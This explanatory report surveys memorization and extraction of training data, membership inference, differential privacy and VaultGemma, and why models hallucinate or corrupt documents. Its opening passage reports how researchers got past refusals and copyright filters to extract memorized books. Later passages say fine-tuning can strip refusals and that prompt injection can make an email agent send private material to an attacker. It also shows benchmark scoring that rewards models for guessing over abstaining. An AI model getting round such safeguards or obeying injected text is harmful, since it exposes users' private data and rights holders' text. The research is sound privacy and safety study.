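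GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted the extraction at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more, so the refusals had concealed memorized text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 needed no jailbreak, although a filter against reciting copyrighted material sometimes cut off Gemini's output, and the experimenters had to work around it. They decline to rank the four models because they chose different settings for each, partly to avoid such filters.

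The researchers told the companies in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some systems. These models are now more than a year old, so we can't tell from the results how much a current model would reveal.

### What extraction proves

If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage almost exactly, it must have memorized the passage, and the passage or a copy of it must have been in the training data. Failure to extract a passage proves much less, because a model may refuse the request, as GPT-4.1 did. Copyright cases also raise the question of whether the output could replace the original for a paying reader. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that people often confuse these questions, and that would-be plaintiffs have begun to rely on weak evidence as a result.

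*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce as much as 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who worked on both book studies, criticises its method. The paper counted any match of five consecutive words, where the field normally requires 50 tokens, and pooled the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt. Each prompt also contained a detailed summary of the excerpt. A good model could produce many five-word matches by chance or by rearranging words from the summary.

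Running the procedure on books published after the models were trained could have shown how many matches were false. Cooper and colleagues had run such a test on Llama and found that, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came anywhere near their threshold of 0.1%. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* has no such test, but it reports that GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result the paper treats as close to zero.

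The criticism concerns the percentages. Cooper accepts that the paper also contains genuine copies, the longest about 460 words, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text in leading models. Larch's maker might train the model to refuse to recite books, but a customer's fine-tuning might undo that.

The 50-token minimum is meant to prevent false claims of memorization, and leaking shorter sequences can also cause harm. A phone number is much shorter but can still be good evidence of memorization, because a model has only a one in ten million chance of guessing seven random digits.

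### Was this text in the training set?

In the simplest form of membership inference, the attacker measures how well the model predicts a text and concludes that the text was in the training set if the prediction is unusually good. Researchers summarise the results as an AUC, the chance that the attack rates a random training text as more likely to be in the training set than a random text from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

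In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. On Pythia models, the attacks had AUCs below 0.6 for nearly every type of text except computer code. Their first explanation is that developers train on huge datasets and usually go through them only about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Their second is that texts held out of training often share wording with texts in the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred somewhere in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in held-out code.

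*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) examines the same difficulty through extraction. It shows that a model can sometimes complete a text that was never in the training set, if a text counts as part of the set only when it shares a long enough sequence with it. For example, Larch's maker could delete the woman's post but leave her number in someone else's reply.

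Studies that reported much better results often had a faulty comparison. To test an attack, researchers need texts that the model did not train on but that otherwise resemble its training data. Developers seldom set such texts aside, so researchers used newer ones. In a benchmark called WikiMIA, the training texts are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the outside texts are articles from after 2023. A simple program that counted words, with no access to the model, learned to tell old articles from new, identifying 94.7% of the older articles while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) found strong differences of this sort between training and outside texts in all six after-the-fact datasets it examined.

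Removing duplicates can introduce another bias. Suppose a collection contains two copies of a rare document. If both end up in the training set, the developer removes one, but if both end up in the held-out set and the developer only checks that set against the training data, both remain. The two sets then differ for a reason unrelated to the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing duplicates from the entire collection before splitting it, but nobody can do that for a model that has already been trained.

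When a model's training records are public, researchers can compare texts it has seen with unseen texts of the same kind. This works because developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts a model sees just before a given moment are similar to those it sees afterwards. Wang and colleagues took a copy of Pythia saved partway through training and compared texts it had already seen with texts it had not. Word-counting programs could no longer tell the two sets apart. Neither could any of six published attacks, whose AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, where 0.5 is chance.

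An attack that uses much more compute does better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, some with a given text and some without, to learn what difference the text makes, but the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. It rose from 0.620 to 0.744 for one small model when they trained it twice on half the data. They found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a text and how easily one could detect that it was in the training data, so a good result on one test is little evidence of a good result on the other.

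Fine-tuning is riskier because it often repeats a small dataset several times. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tests an attack that tries to distinguish training records from other records. It reports AUCs of 0.74 and 0.77 on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, both fully fine-tuned on a medical dataset. On the smaller model, the attack identified 12.4% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If a hospital fine-tuned Larch on the records of 1,000 patients, a similar attack might correctly identify 124 of them and wrongly flag ten out of 1,000 other people. This would be a serious leak if the patients all attended an HIV clinic.

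To prove that a company trained a model on her books, a writer needs to show that her test would rarely give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that she can't show this for a commercial model, because nobody outside the company can retrain it without her books. Comparing how the model responds to the published book and to an unpublished draft doesn't help either, since the model may have learned phrases in the published version from reviews.

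In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) find that the attacks do work when the tester combines evidence from many documents. This strengthens the signal, but it doesn't answer Zhang and colleagues' objection about false accusations.

They do offer a solution for writers who plan ahead. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it, then check how the model ranks that number among all the possible ones. If the model wasn't trained on the number, its chance of ranking in the top k of N possibilities is at most k/N, so ranking first among a billion would be overwhelming evidence that the model was trained on it. Watermarks and long extracted passages can also serve as proof. None of these methods helps the woman on the forum, because she didn't plant anything in her post.

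### Leaks that need no memorized text

A model can also reveal things about people who were never in its training data. If someone writes under a pseudonym about missing the last ferry, her daughter's exams and the side effects of a particular drug, Larch may be able to infer her town, approximate age and illness using general information about ferries, schools and drugs learned in training. A patient investigator could do the same, but Larch could do it for thousands of people at little expense. Deleting personal data from the training set would not prevent this, and neither would differential privacy, which does not limit what a model can infer from its input.

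Agents create another risk because they work with private material they have just been given. An agent that manages someone's email may have that person's inbox, calendar and notes from earlier conversations in its context, which is the text the model reads before it answers. Prompt injection can make the agent send some of this material to an attacker.

A model can also reveal private information without an attacker. Suppose a patient asks Larch to tell her employer that she will be away on Thursday, and Larch, trying to be helpful, adds that she is having a biopsy. The message would be accurate, and Larch would have had good reason to read her medical record, but it would have given the information to the wrong person. A tester can easily check whether the message mentions the biopsy, but has to decide case by case whether it should, since the same sentence would be proper in a letter to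 her surgeon.

These leaks are easier to repair than memorization in that the hospital can keep the medical record out of the agent's context, or delete a stored note, and the change takes effect at once. But an agent that can't see the record can't answer questions about it, so the hospital has to decide in advance which tasks need which information. Long-term memory makes this harder, because a detail the patient mentioned for one purpose in March may still be available when she asks for something different in June.

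## What does differential privacy protect, and what does it cost?

Developers can judge most protections against memorization only by attacking the finished model, and a failed attack is weak evidence that the protection works. Differential privacy limits every attack in advance, including those nobody has invented yet. It adds randomness to training so that the model would probably be much the same with or without any one piece of data.

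A simple version of the idea comes from social surveys. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have taken an illegal drug. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. People who have taken the drug say yes three-quarters of the time, and people who haven't say yes a quarter of the time, so a yes doesn't prove that the person has taken it. But if 400 out of 1,000 people say yes, the researchers can estimate that about 300 have taken the drug. The randomness largely averages out among 1,000 people, but it could easily hide the true figure in a group of ten.

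### The definition

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. In the form now common for language models, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, also use, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit, such as one person's data, and for every set O of possible results. In words, adding or removing one unit can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. For Larch, O might be all the models that complete the woman's name with her phone number.

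At ε = 0 (and δ = 0), one unit makes no difference to how likely any result is. At ε = 1 it can make a result 2.7 times as likely, at ε = 2 about 7.4 times, and at ε = 10 about 22,000 times. In the survey, a yes is three times as likely from a drug user as from anyone else, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The allowance δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full could satisfy the definition, because each record would have only a small chance of being chosen.

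The same inequality limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of people whose records were not in the training data, then at ε = 2 it can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of people whose records were. By comparison, *What Hard Tokens Reveal* reported 12.4% for a fine-tuned medical model. At ε = 10, the inequality would allow an attack to flag everyone whose records were in the training data. Weak guarantees may still be useful in practice. McKenna and colleagues note that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but they cite earlier work in which even larger values stopped attackers from reconstructing training examples.

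Differential privacy also survives reuse, because of a property that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls post-processing invariance. Nothing anyone does with the output of a private procedure can weaken the guarantee, unless they go back to the private data. If Larch's maker had pretrained it privately, the same limit would apply to the law firm's copy, the laptop version, the start-up's student model and every article that Larch wrote. A customer could still remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, but the woman would lose some protection only if someone trained on her post again.

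### Training with noise

The standard method is called DP-SGD, for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would affect the loss. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch and computes a separate gradient for each example.
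2. It clips each gradient. If the gradient, treated as an arrow, is longer than a fixed limit, the program shortens it to that limit without changing its direction.
3. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the result.
4. It updates the weights with this noisy average and starts again with a new batch.
5. A second program, the privacy accountant, works out the total ε for all the steps together.

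With the clipping limit set to 1, steps 1 to 3 give

g̃ = (1/B) Σ clip(∇ℓ(θ; x_i)) + σ̄ · N(0, I)

where B is the number of examples in the batch, ∇ℓ(θ; x_i) is the gradient for example x_i at the current weights θ, and N(0, I) is a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The size of the noise, σ̄, is known as the noise-batch ratio.

Larch can't predict the digits of the woman's phone number, so her post might have a gradient of length 8. Clipping divides that gradient by 8, which brings it down to 1, the limit for every page. The developer needs this limit to know how much noise will hide one example. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), DP-SGD imposes the limit by clipping because it has no way to derive a tight limit for the training procedure.

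Every training step reveals a little more about the data, so the developer chooses a total ε beforehand and sets the noise to stay within it. Adding up a separate ε for each step would greatly overstate the total. Privacy accounting methods give a much lower figure, partly because each example is used in only a random subset of the steps.

### Why the batches are huge and the models small

The noise has to be large enough to hide any one example's contribution to the sum of the batch's gradients. Dividing that sum by the batch size also shrinks the noise, so doubling the batch roughly halves the noise in the average. Larger batches use each example more often, however, so they need somewhat more noise in the sum, which offsets part of the reduction.

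VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with differential privacy, shows how much batch size matters. Its batches contained about 518,000 sequences, and the noise added to the sum of the gradients had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to about 1.2 millionths of the limit for each weight. Over a billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04 times the limit. The average gradient can be as long as the limit, but it is usually much shorter because the gradients of different examples point in different directions. With the same noise in the sum and a batch of 1,024, the noise vector would be about 19 times as long as the limit.

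These batches use up computing power that could otherwise go into a larger model. The number of arithmetic operations needed for training is roughly

C = 6 · M · B · S · T

where M is the number of weights, B the number of sequences in a batch, S the number of tokens in a sequence and T the number of steps. If C is fixed, a larger B means that something else has to shrink.

To find the best balance, McKenna and colleagues trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels and fitted a function to predict the loss. The best private model was usually at most a tenth the size of the best non-private one. For 10^22 training operations, they put the best size at about 100 million weights with privacy and 10 billion without. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, they found little benefit in going beyond about 10^20 operations and 114 million weights, unless the developer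 also collected more data or accepted a larger ε. Ideally, a billion-weight model would have data from a billion people, at ε of about 10.

Their experiments used an older kind of model that fills in masked words, and they calculated the effect of large batches without training on them. But Google later planned VaultGemma with a refined version of the method, which predicted the model's final loss to within 1%.

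### What VaultGemma lost

Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion weights, trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. The privacy guarantee is ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google kept the sequences this short partly so that it could use large batches. Even so, the model processed some 53 trillion tokens, or around 50,000 per weight, compared with the 20 per weight usually recommended for training without privacy.

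The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, which Google treats as its non-private counterpart.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions without options) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | about 25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | about 25 |
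| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 50 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 50 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | 33 |

The largest drop is on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall a fact without answer options. The difference is less than seven points on BoolQ, which supplies a passage to read. VaultGemma also barely beats guessing on the harder science questions, so the loss is not limited to recall. Gemma 3 is a newer model with a better training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

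Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Its example, the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, came out in 2019, closer to six years earlier. GPT-2 scored lower than VaultGemma on TriviaQA (6.0) but higher on HellaSwag (47.9).

Private training may also make a model more likely to invent facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same data mixture but is twice the size. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though all the Wikipedia articles were newer than its training data. One possible cause is that noise spreads a model's probability over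 more possible next words, which makes wrong answers more likely. Ramesh and colleagues found this spread in experiments with private fine-tuning.

They also tested how often a fact must appear in training for a private model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries, and showed it each fact between 1 and 60 times per pass for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned even the facts shown once per pass. At ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those shown 900 times in total. These thresholds apply to a very small dataset, and VaultGemma did learn some facts at ε = 2 because its enormous batches dilute the noise. The result is still worrying for Larch, which has only a few dozen pages from which to learn the infant dose, because clipping and noise apply to those pages exactly as they do to the forum post.

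*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that DP-SGD often protects against the wrong attacker. It hides the training data even from someone who has the model's weights, but many companies let outsiders see only the outputs, so they accept the drawbacks of more protection than they need. This objection is reasonable for a model that people can use only through a provider's servers, but Larch's maker published the weights, so the stronger protection is appropriate for Larch.

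Nobody appears to have released a larger language model with fully private pretraining since VaultGemma. VaultGemma was the only privately pretrained model that Ramesh and colleagues tested in their study, published in September 2026.

### No memorization, or 7.6%?

Google ran the standard 50-token test on about a million passages sampled evenly from VaultGemma's training data. It detected no memorization, even when it allowed up to 10% of the continuation to differ. The same test detected memorization in every non-private Gemma model, so this is good evidence that private training protects typical passages.

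In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose 14,460 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. Each passage appeared at least five times in the Pile and had only one continuation there.

| Model | Exact, one attempt | Up to 10% different, one attempt | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
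| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

In one case VaultGemma completed a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that it was very unlikely to produce by chance. Private training probably reduced memorization, but the comparison with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B can't show by how much. Gemma 2 2B is twice the size of VaultGemma, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data.

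The two results are compatible because VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. A random sample of training text consists mostly of passages that appear once, where the guarantee is strongest. If a passage appears in k sequences, removing all of them is like removing one sequence k times over, and the factor e^ε applies each time:

(e^ε)^k = e^(kε)

For one copy at ε = 2, the factor is e^2, or about 7. For five copies it is e^10, or about 22,000.

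Suppose the woman's post contains seven digits that Larch would have a one in ten million chance of producing if it hadn't been trained on the post. If Larch had VaultGemma's guarantee and its training data included the post once, that chance could rise to at most about 7 in ten million. With five copies the limit is about 1 in 450, and with seven it is 12%. (The contribution of δ is too small to matter here.) The true chance may be far lower than these limits. But seven copies is realistic, because Google's own sampling could put the same document into VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. Google counted repeated sequences as separate units.

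Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that as a result VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain.

Diwan and colleagues also ran 200 prompts that paired a common first name with a phrase such as "Email address of". In two outputs (1%), they found details that they could match to real people through a web search. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 3.6%. They couldn't check whether the details were in Google's training data, and they call the result "not calibrated evidence of memorization". A model could sometimes produce a real person's details by combining a common name with a well-known employer. If the details did come from the training data, they may have appeared on many pages, and then the leak wouldn't violate the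 guarantee.

### Whose data counts as one unit?

An ε means little unless we know how D and D′ may differ. The glossary entry *event-level privacy*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a unit of one event, such as a single transaction or database row. VaultGemma's unit, a sequence of 1,024 tokens, is similarly narrow. Google split long documents into several sequences, so a patient's 10,000-token account of her illness would occupy about ten units. It also packed short documents together, so one unit could contain posts by several people.

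A broader unit is everything one person contributed. Sinha and McKenna consider this the better choice when a developer knows which data belong to which user, as the maker of a messaging app would. Protecting this unit reduces the model's accuracy more, because a dataset contains fewer people than pages and each person can affect the model more than a single page can.

For text from the web, no unit fits well. Larch's maker can't tell which pages the same person wrote. Even if it could, someone else might have quoted the woman's number in a reply, and the number would then count as part of that person's data. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) cites Brown and others, who concluded that neither differential privacy nor data cleaning fully meets the expectations of the people whose text is used. Their reasons were that a unit is hard to choose, that public and private text aren't clearly separated, and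 that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on its context.

### Private fine-tuning

Many organizations that want differential privacy take a model that someone else pretrained without it and add noise only during fine-tuning. This is much cheaper, and the model has already learned the language. For example, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the method to a code-completion model that learns from users' private code. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 talk about Google's software for this purpose, Sinha defined the threat as the extraction of the fine-tuning data.

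The guarantee covers only what the model learns during private fine-tuning. If the hospital privately fine-tuned Larch on its patients' records, an attacker could learn little about any one record, but might still extract the woman's phone number, which Larch had memorized in pretraining. Google's technical report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, especially when attackers can download the weights. The guarantee also fails for any record already in the pretraining data, because the model learned from that copy without noise.

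Ramesh and colleagues tested how differential privacy affects factual accuracy by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. Some were about AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was pretrained. An automatic checker marked 32.9% of the model's claims on these AI topics correct before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with differential privacy, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model gained little or nothing. The checker did not always agree with human annotators, but they also found more unsupported claims in the private model's text.

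Private fine-tuning hardly affected GPT-J's knowledge from pretraining. This is reassuring for a hospital that relies on Larch's general medical knowledge, but it also suggests that private fine-tuning won't remove the phone number from Larch.

### Scrubbing and synthetic data

Scrubbing means deleting or masking identifying details before training. It works best where differential privacy is weakest. For example, a filter that recognises phone numbers can remove the woman's number from every page that contains it. But a filter is unlikely to catch a combination of harmless-looking details, such as her ferry, her daughter's exams and her medication, and scrubbing provides no ε to measure how much protection remains. Ramesh and colleagues regard simple anonymization as insufficient. The two methods can be combined, and Google also filtered certain personal information out of VaultGemma's training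 data, according to the *vaultgemma-1b* model card.

Developers can also turn the private data into synthetic text and train on that instead. In DistilDP, an existing method described in *DP-OPD* (2026), a developer trains a teacher model with DP-SGD, uses it to generate new text, and then trains a student on that text in the ordinary way. Because the student never sees the original data, the teacher's privacy guarantee extends to it by post-processing, without further noise. *DP-OPD* proposes keeping the teacher secret and adding the noise while training the student. Training a large teacher privately takes a lot of compute, and *DP-SelFT* (2026) avoids this by generating private synthetic text through calls to an existing model's interface.

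With synthetic text, the hospital could use its privacy budget once and then train any number of models, or share the text with other hospitals. The guarantee would again cover only the hospital's records, so text that the teacher had memorized in its own pretraining could still appear in the synthetic letters. The letters would also lack anything that the noise kept the teacher from learning. If only three of the hospital's patients have the metabolic disease, the synthetic letters will probably omit their treatment or get it wrong.

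## Why do models lose or invent information?

Models invent facts even when nobody adds noise to their training. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

If Larch gives a wrong dose, it may never have stored the right one, or it may have stored it but failed to output it. A doctor can't tell which happened from the answer alone.

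### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, should get some arbitrary facts wrong even if its training text contains no errors. Arbitrary facts are those that no rule could predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if each kind of statement is as common in its output as in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model that gave some group of statements too much probability could lower its loss just by scaling that probability down.

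Suppose Larch's pretraining text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears thousands of times, but 20 million people's birthdays appear exactly once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that person's birthday. Similarly, the next statement drawn from the same source would have about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the text. This way of estimating what is missing from a sample goes back to Alan Turing.

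A calibrated model therefore has to make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays it has never seen. Only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false, and the model will be wrong at least about 20% of the time. The model may have memorized every birthday that appears once in the data; we use those birthdays only to estimate how many are missing.

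Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For birthdays, their theorem says that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where err is the error rate, sr the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, N the number of training statements, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. With sr = 20%, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. With a million statements it drops below 8%, and with a thousand the formula guarantees nothing. They also showed that a calibrated model can get close to sr, so the estimate of 20% is about right as well as being a minimum.

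The same paper gives a more general argument, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Any language model can serve as a classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and

err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_class is the share it misclassifies, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and wrong statements. If it misclassifies 10% of the mixture, the model will produce errors in at least about 20% of its output, less the two small corrections. This explains why models seldom misspell words but often invent birthdays, since spelling has patterns that a classifier can learn.

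Some errors are not caused by missing data. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

The infant dose appears on a few dozen pages, so the counting argument gives no reason to expect Larch to get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason why models must make errors on facts that appear repeatedly, or on arithmetic. If Larch does get the dose wrong, it may have lacked the capacity to store it, or some of the pages may have been wrong, perhaps because somebody planted a false dose.

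Kalai and Vempala's theory also uses an odd definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the definition covers anything the source of the training text could contain, true or not. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it correctly states something that Wikipedia leaves out. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports an attempt to turn the minimum into a formula for predicting actual error rates. The formula's coefficients varied greatly with the model and the data, so Larch's maker could not use the theorem to predict how often Larch will be wrong.

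### Declining to answer

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is less pessimistic than the title. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it is very badly calibrated, so δ is large and the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

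Developers already give up some calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* deliberately reduced calibration by shifting probability towards facts that the model had learned well, and hallucination fell.

The hospital could also connect Larch to a drug database. Kalai and Vempala support this approach even when the database contains only information from the training text, because the model no longer has to store every fact in its weights. Larch would still have to find the right entry and copy the dose correctly.

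Benchmarks often discourage models from abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose between models partly by such scores, so they end up favoring models that guess.

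A grader can fix this by subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is three points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

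Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add to the old idea of penalizing wrong answers by proposing that the question state the penalty, so that a model can guess in a quiz and abstain when an error would be serious. They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

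*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that comparing answers also misses consistent mistakes. If many web pages repeat a myth about a drug, Larch may give it in both answers.

### How often current models invent answers

Artificial Analysis' benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. At the benchmark's release in November, the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

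By early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement over the year is probably larger than it looks.

Fable 5.2, the model with the best recall, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. For Fable 5.2, this is about 12/21, or 57%.

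Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, at 8%. A small model can get a low rate by declining most of the questions it can't answer, so a hospital that chose a model by this number alone might get one that knows very little. The net score subtracts only one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is far too low for drug doses.

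### Rewriting the same text

When Larch turns a doctor's notes into a letter, the notes already contain the facts it needs. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors here, because a program could in principle check the letter against the notes and reject it if they disagree. Models still make such errors, which accumulate when one output becomes the next input.

If a model keeps 99% of the facts each time it rewrites a document, and never restores one that it has lost, then after 20 rewrites the document contains

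0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

or 82% of the original facts. After 100 rewrites it contains 37%. To keep 98% after 20 rewrites, the model would have to keep 99.9% each time.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 texts each from book summaries, film scripts and news articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then split each result into separate claims and checked them against the original.

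One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a passing car. After being translated into Thai and back 100 times, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. On the news articles, Llama lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen less text in some languages than in others. The loss was much worse in a harder test, where each round passed through four other languages and a randomly chosen model did each translation. After ten rounds of this test, only about 5% of the claims still matched the original.

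Rewording text in English also caused a steady loss of facts, though the prompt told the models to preserve the full meaning. But when the experimenters removed nearly all the randomness from Llama's word choice, translation through French lost a little information in the first two rounds and then stabilised. Stricter instructions also helped.

For larger models and office work, the best evidence comes from Microsoft Research. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every task came with a second task that reversed it. For example, a model had to split an organisation's accounts into files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so nobody had to write out correct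 answers.

Each test consisted of ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The model started every edit afresh, with the current document and some related but irrelevant files. For each field, a program extracted the content and compared it with the original. Changing 200 grams of butter in a recipe to 0.2 kilograms didn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowered it a lot.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Tests with at least one severe failure |
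|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |
| Calculated: 99% kept per edit | 98.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% | – |

The best three models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished close to the 82% in the calculation, but individual documents did not decline smoothly. Laban and colleagues counted a failure as severe if a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points, and these failures caused about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no severe failures in most of its tests. A user who checks the first few edits may therefore find them nearly perfect and miss a later one that badly damages the document.

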